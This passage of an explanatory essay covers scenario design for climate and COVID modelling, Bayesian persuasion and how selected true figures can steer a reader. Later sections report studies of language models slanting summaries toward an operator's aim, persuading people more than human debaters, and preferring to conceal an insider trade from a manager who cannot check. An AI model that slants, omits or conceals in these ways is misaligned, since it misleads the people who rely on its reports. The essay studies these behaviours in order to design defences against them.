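Every scenario also assumes that climate change does no damage to farming, economic growth or anything else in society. In the High scenario, the planet warms by 3.3°C with no effect on the economy, so a reader who took it for a complete picture of that future would be badly misled. The scenarios leave the damage out because other researchers will use them to estimate it, and would otherwise count it twice.

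### Two questions at a time

Epidemic modellers have to choose their scenarios much faster. At the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which started in December 2020, teams each projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same assumptions, and the Hub combined their results. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it completed 16 rounds, about one every six weeks, with projections reaching 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

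In almost every round, the organisers picked two uncertainties or interventions and gave each two levels, making four scenarios. For example, childhood vaccines might be authorised or not, and a new variant might spread more or less easily. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) explains that a coordinating team designed the scenarios around questions from state and federal health officials, then refined them with the modellers.

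According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the factors usually considered for the scenarios were vaccination, measures such as distancing, new variants and fading immunity. Vaccination featured in 11 of the 16 rounds. Varying all four factors at two levels each would have taken 16 scenarios, so in each round the organisers had to fix some factors or leave them to the modellers.

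### How often reality came near a scenario

For most uncertainties, the Hub chose a low and a high level that it hoped would bracket the true value. For instance, if two scenarios assumed that vaccination would reach 70% and the other two assumed 80%, a real figure of 76% would count as a success. The Hub's 14 published rounds included 28 such pairs of levels. Howerton and colleagues had suitable data for 19 of them, and the real value fell between the two levels in 14.

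In seven of the 14 rounds, the scenarios went out of date because a variant they didn't include became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The Hub cancelled another round before publication because of the Omicron variant. After Omicron, the organisers began using one axis of the scenarios for hypothetical variants that could evade immunity, and those scenarios stayed usable throughout.

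To separate bad assumptions from bad modelling, Howerton and colleagues looked for the weeks in which a scenario was reasonably close to what happened. These made up 31% of all scenario-weeks, which is better than it sounds because the four scenarios contradict one another, and usually only one or two can be close in any given week.

In those weeks, the combined projection's 95% ranges contained the real figure about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. The projections were much more accurate than assuming that current numbers would continue, but less accurate overall than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which could use newer data. They correctly showed whether numbers were rising, falling or flat 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. However, they predicted only 24% of the increases, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

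The scenarios with assumptions closest to reality produced the best projections in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so some projections were right for the wrong reasons. A table with accurate conditions can also fail if the modellers misjudge how people will react. Two rounds correctly bracketed how easily the Delta variant spread but missed the timing and size of its wave, likely in part because people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer.

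### What officials did with the projections

Howerton and colleagues report that two rounds directly informed the decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022. An earlier round estimated the benefits of vaccinating children, and the rounds that misjudged the Delta wave still gave useful warning that a wave was coming. These reports come from Hub participants, including staff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. They were well placed to know, but they weren't independent and didn't test whether the projections led to better decisions.

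The booster decision depended on the difference between the scenarios with and without a wide campaign. Only one of the two campaigns took place, so a model could predict admissions well and still be wrong about how many the boosters prevented. Howerton and colleagues say that judging the projections for this purpose would need a separate analysis.

*Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* cites a survey in which 45 of 50 US states and territories said that predictive modelling would be useful in the next emergency. But officials depend on others to decide what to model. Early in the pandemic, health departments had little modelling expertise of their own, according to *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*. The Hub gave them projections of cases, admissions and deaths, but not of lost lessons or parents' lost earnings, which an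 official deciding whether to close schools would also want to know about.

That official could raise the matter with the organisers and hope for a different table six weeks later, but a government whose question isn't covered by the seven climate scenarios has to wait six or seven years for the next set. In the meantime it can use *emulators*, fast programs that imitate the full climate models. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect these to fill some of the gaps, but no emulator can yet supply everything the full models do.

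## How a truthful report can steer its reader

Whoever picks the figures in a menu can decide what the reader does, even if every figure is true. This is the main objection to treating a response map as a mere tool, because almost any map large enough to be useful has to be cut down before someone can read it. Economists have worked out how far a selection of true information can influence even a reader who knows exactly how it was selected.

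### The prosecutor's investigation

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both start from a 30% probability that a defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 50%, so without further evidence she acquits everyone. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result of his investigation, so he can't lie or hide anything, but he decides whom to subpoena and which tests to run.

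Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead chooses one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in every seven innocent ones, so 30 guilty and 30 innocent people have incriminating results. A judge who sees such a result puts the probability of guilt at 50% and convicts. She acquits the other 40, who are all innocent. This investigation raises the conviction rate from 0 to 60%, even though the judge knows how the prosecutor designed it and why.

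(At 50% the judge is exactly undecided, and the model assumes she convicts. If she needed slightly more, an investigation that incriminated 29 innocent people would still give the prosecutor 59 convictions.)

The judge gains nothing from this evidence. She would get 70 verdicts right if she acquitted everybody, and with the prosecutor's investigation she also gets 70 right, made up of 30 convictions and 40 acquittals.

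A rational reader's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to her belief before it, which limits how often the prosecutor can win. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Since each conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, he can't win convictions in more than 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can gain whenever there is some information he would share if he had it and a slight change in the reader's beliefs wouldn't change her choice. The second condition nearly always holds when she has only a few options.

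### Four true rows about a bank

The bank regulator's full table had three true announcements, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose the regulator sees only four rows:

| Regulator announces | Probability of failure that results |
|---|---|
| **0.1** | **0.1** |
| 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **0.9** | **0.9** |

All four are correct, but they leave out the fixed point at 0.5. The selection still looks fair because it includes two reassuring announcements and two alarming ones.

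A careful regulator could suspect that some announcement between those in the second and third rows would match its outcome, because the outcome is 0.2 below the announcement in the second row and 0.2 above it in the third. But these four rows don't show whether the curve crosses the diagonal or jumps over it, so the regulator would have to ask for more information.

The choice of columns matters as much as the choice of rows. Suppose taxpayers guarantee the deposits. After an announcement of 0.1, the bank keeps attracting deposits, and taxpayers lose $40 billion if it fails. After 0.5 or 0.9, the large depositors leave early, the bank shrinks, and a failure costs taxpayers $2 billion. Multiplying each loss by the probability of failure gives an expected loss of $4 billion at 0.1, $1 billion at 0.5 and $1.8 billion at 0.9.

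A regulator that sticks to true announcements and picks the best figure it can see will then choose as follows:

| Rows shown | Outcome shown | Announcement chosen | Chance of failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | probability of failure | 0.1 | 10% | $4 billion |
| all | expected loss | 0.5 | 50% | $1 billion |
| the four above | probability of failure | 0.1 | 10% | $4 billion |
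| the four above | expected loss | 0.9 | 90% | $1.8 billion |

Whoever prepares the menu can therefore get the regulator to make any of the three true announcements without including a false entry. (The 0.5 is unstable, so the regulator would have to announce it once and not revise it.) The choice of which outcome to compute can steer the reader, much as the choice of which forensic test to run can.

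The judge knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation, which is why he can't win convictions more than 60% of the time. A regulator that mistakes the menu's four rows for the whole map has no such protection, so the menu can mislead it every time.

### Reading an omission as bad news

Economists also have a strong reply to this. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a sceptical buyer can force sellers to reveal the truth when the sellers may keep quiet but can't lie.

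Suppose a sender draws a number from 1 to 5 and can show it or hide it. The receiver guesses the number, and the sender wants the guess to be high. If every sender hid their number, the best guess would be the average, 3, so a sender with a 4 or a 5 does better to show it. That leaves 1, 2 and 3 hidden, with an average of 2, so a sender with a 3 now shows it too. The average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so a sender with a 2 also shows it. Only a 1 stays hidden, and the receiver correctly infers that a hidden number is a 1. Economists call this *unravelling*.

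The same argument applies to the bank. Suppose the regulator knows that the company running the predictor wants 0.1 announced and has figures for the losses. If a failure after that announcement would cost less than $10 billion, the expected loss would be under $1 billion. Announcing 0.1 would then beat announcing 0.5 on losses too, and the company would gladly include the column. If the company leaves it out, the regulator can conclude that the loss is higher and choose something else, so the omission doesn't help the company.

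This is the best defence of partial menus, but it holds only if the regulator knows that the figures exist and which outcome the company prefers. If it doesn't know whether the company wants the bank rescued or closed, a missing row at 0.5 could be bad news for either plan, and a sceptical regulator can't tell which way to correct. The company must also be able to disclose the figures easily and in a form the regulator can trust.

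*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives the exact condition on cost. Full disclosure remains a possible equilibrium as long as disclosing never costs more than the value that the worst information would imply, though there may also be equilibria in which some senders stay silent. The theory also covers senders who may have nothing to disclose. This is common for a predictor, which may never have computed the missing row. With a million possible bulletins about twenty banks, any readable menu leaves out nearly all of them, so a regulator can't assume that each omission hides something unfavorable.

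*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) gives a commercial reason to doubt that AI companies would unravel in this way. When many similar products compete, a company may attract more use by seeming trustworthy and flattering its users than by producing answers they can check. Buyers would then never develop the suspicion that the argument depends on.

### Receivers who aren't suspicious enough

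Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in the laboratory with a simple game in which a sender has private information and a receiver has to act on whatever the sender discloses. They also asked senders and receivers what they believed about each other.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond to silence, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least until they got repeated feedback.

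In the game with five numbers, suppose senders hide every 1 and every 2, and receivers guess 2 whenever a sender stays silent. The hidden numbers average 1.5, so the guess is half a point too high on average. A sender gains a point by hiding a 1 and loses nothing by hiding a 2. Withholding makes sense with receivers like these, and the senders in the experiment seem to have understood that.

Feedback over many rounds can teach laboratory players what silence usually meant, but the bank regulator, with one bank and one announcement, gets no such practice. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence", and regulators could benefit from the same help.

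### Defaults, order and wording

A complete menu can still influence its reader. Software might put the row for 0.1 at the top, or preselect that row and announce it unless the regulator changes the setting.

Researchers disagree about how much such things matter. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of *choice architecture*, the design of how options appear. They found an average effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, with larger effects for changes to the structure of a decision, such as defaults, than for changes to the information given. They also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Later that year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected for this bias with a different method and got an average close to zero, though they allowed that some interventions may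 work. So neither the average nor a striking result from one well-known default is much of a guide to the effect of any single menu.

The order of options can also matter, at least when people know little about them. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick (1998) studied elections in Ohio, where officials rotate the order of names between precincts. In about half of the 118 races, candidates did better where their names came first, by 2.5 percentage points on average. A regulator with a week to study one bank should be harder to sway than a voter facing a list of unfamiliar names, though this is a guess.

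*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) provides better evidence on whether AI systems arrange true facts to suit an aim. It tested twelve configurations of language models on 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. A model first wrote a neutral summary for the person deciding. It then wrote another from the same facts, with instructions that gave it a role in an institution and an objective, such as increasing enrolment. The instructions never asked it to mislead anyone.

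The models hardly ever dropped facts. In the worst case, the difference between the numbers of favourable and unfavourable facts included shifted by about one fact in every eleven summaries. But all twelve moved favourable facts nearer the front and worded the facts to suit the institution. In the configuration with the largest shift in order, the share of pairs with the favourable fact first rose by 17 percentage points. The change in wording could be as slight as calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900".

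Nearly all of these summaries would have passed a check for missing rows. However, Giannouris and colleagues measured the texts, not the readers, so their results don't show how many decisions would have changed. They also used another model to judge the wording.

### People who think they have been predicted

Two other findings from 2026 could be read as decisive evidence against menus. One concerns people who believe that an AI has already predicted what they will do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave 1,305 people variants of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. In the main version, Box A holds $1 and Box B holds either $3 or nothing. Participants can take both boxes or only Box B. They learn that an AI has predicted their choice and that Box B contains $3 only if it predicted they would take only Box B. The contents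 are already fixed, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B.

In the first experiment, 41% of participants gave up the guaranteed dollar when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were 42–45% and about 15%. Over both experiments, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. About 31% of one group still gave it up after seeing the AI guess wrongly about them five rounds in a row.

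Naito and Shirado suggest that such predictions bind people to the future they think the AI has foreseen. They don't call this irrational, because a person who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted has a reason to take one box.

None of this shows that a user who reads a menu will consider fewer of its rows. Participants never saw the prediction before choosing, and the AI wasn't really predicting anything. Participants also had an apparent reason to match the prediction, since the $3 seemed to depend on it, whereas a regulator earns nothing by choosing the row that somebody expected. The effect isn't specific to AI either. In hypothetical scenarios about jobs and phone plans, a human expert's prediction influenced people somewhat more than an AI's did.

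The experiments are more directly relevant to the audience. The bank's table has one row for saying nothing, but depositors who know that the regulator is withholding a forecast of their behaviour might act differently from depositors who don't know of any forecast. If so, the table needs two rows for silence. The experiments also raise a doubt about Hudson's shortcut for long menus, in which the user first asks a predictor which option they will end up choosing. Someone who knows that a prediction of their choice exists may be somewhat inclined towards it, though nobody has tested this.

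### A persuader with more to say

The other finding comes from 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, reported by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI systems moved attitudes on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the questions, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. When participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, an AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by about 21p compared with an unrelated chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7p.

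The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its writing. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

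These systems were told to persuade and weren't limited to true statements, so the experiment doesn't test truthful menus. A printed table with 101 rows also can't respond to its reader. The risk comes from the explanation that accompanies the table. If the regulator asks a chatbot to explain the options, and the chatbot offers thirty accurate points about announcing 0.1 and five about announcing 0.5, the regulator may conclude that 0.1 is better because the chatbot said more about it.

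When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would reassure someone worried about a nation's political opinions, but it doesn't much help a regulator, which can't take back an announcement once depositors have reacted.

### Motive and accident

A system may slant a summary to get a particular result, or its summary may influence the reader just as much by accident. Telling these cases apart is useful because they call for different remedies.

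*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) shows how this steering can happen by accident. Suppose a traveller cares only about a hotel's price, location and cancellation policy. If a language model also reads reviews praising something else, it becomes more likely to recommend a hotel that fails the traveller's requirements, even though it has all the relevant facts. A predictor that has just read several stories about successful bank rescues might likewise favour reassuring rows. Testers can check for this by changing only the irrelevant material and seeing whether the menu changes.

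Testing for motive requires a different method. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses a scenario in which a model trades shares on an inside tip and then has to say whether it had one. In one version its manager already knows about the tip, and in the other she knows only what the model reports. Money played no part in this comparison. When the manager didn't know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points stronger in the model Gemma and 13 points stronger in the model Qwen. The chance to mislead her therefore contributed to the preference, although its size depended on how the researchers framed the scenario.

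Testers could try the same thing with the bank by asking for a menu for each of two regulators, only one of whom has already seen the losses. A system that omits details only for brevity should leave the losses out more often for the regulator who has seen them. If it leaves them out more often for the other regulator, it probably has an incentive to keep that regulator uninformed.

The motive for steering the reader may come from outside the model. In the JANUS scenarios, it came from an institution's instructions, and the same models wrote more balanced summaries without them. A predictor like LawZero's, trained to have no preference about what follows its answers, would still produce a slanted menu if the company deploying it instructed the summarising software to encourage calm.

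### What might help

The simplest protection is to fix the grid and the outcomes before the predictor sees the case. A rule might require the probability of failure, the losses to taxpayers and the losses to depositors for every whole percentage from 0 to 100. Nobody can then drop a row because of its contents, deliberately or not. Similarly, the major medical journals accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling anyone.

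But a rule set in advance can still steer the reader if the sender writes it. The prosecutor gets his 60% by committing to his investigation in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can commit like this does at least as well as in any other form of communication with a rational reader. A bank that wrote the grid for its own regulator could permanently leave out the losses and cite the rule whenever anyone complained. The regulator, or someone with no stake in the answer, should write the grid.

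A fine grid also lets the reader check for fixed points between the listed announcements. Suppose the outcome never moves by more than two points for each point in the announcement, as with the bank. If two neighbouring whole percentages both lead to outcomes above the announcement, or both below it, and the gaps between announcement and outcome add up to more than three points, then no fixed point lies between them. Where the gaps are smaller, the regulator can ask for outcomes at tenths of a point.

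Letting users ask their own questions is one remedy, because a user who can enter any announcement and any outcome doesn't depend on somebody else's selection. But a regulator that never thinks to ask about taxpayers will never see the $40 billion. Writing the question also doesn't let the user control how the system words its answer. In JANUS, the user's request was identical in both versions, and only the instructions behind it differed. The system should therefore answer users' queries with plain figures, and the operator's instructions should be open to inspection.

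Putting the options in random order would stop anyone from choosing which comes first. That seems sensible for twenty rival bulletins, though whichever lands at the top may still benefit. It would be a mistake for the bank's percentages, because the regulator needs them in numerical order to see where the outcomes cross the announcements. Giannouris and colleagues shuffled the facts before the models saw them, and the models still moved the favourable ones forward. Ordinary code should therefore shuffle the list after it is finished, and a fixed template should supply the wording.

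A second predictor could look for what the first left out. This works best if the two have opposite interests. If one company wants 0.1 announced and another wants the bank wound down, the second has a reason to show the losses, so the regulator doesn't have to be sceptical enough to guess them. Two systems under the same instructions would help much less, since all twelve configurations in JANUS slanted their wording in the same direction. The second might still catch accidental omissions if it hadn't read the same irrelevant material.

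The last possibility is to tell the reader what is missing. A note under a menu of four rows could state that the predictor computed 101, give the rule that picked these four, and list the outcomes left out. This addresses the weakness that Jin and colleagues found, because the reader no longer has to notice an omission before becoming suspicious of it.

The note's content makes a large difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds about a policy. It moved them 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any label, and 13.1 points with a prominent notice that it was an AI. When the notice also gave the chatbot's aim and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal that aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required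 chatbot providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but nearly everybody in the experiment already knew that.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used a similar pair of warnings. The first warned that language models may present information selectively, and the second added which way this model had been instructed to push. For a menu, the second kind would name the announcement the operator hopes for, giving readers the direction that unravelling depends on.

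In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, even the frankest notice removed only half of the persuasive effect, and notices may become less effective as people get used to them. A company could also write a dishonest notice, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. For the bank, an auditor could run the same predictor on all 101 announcements and compare the result with the note.
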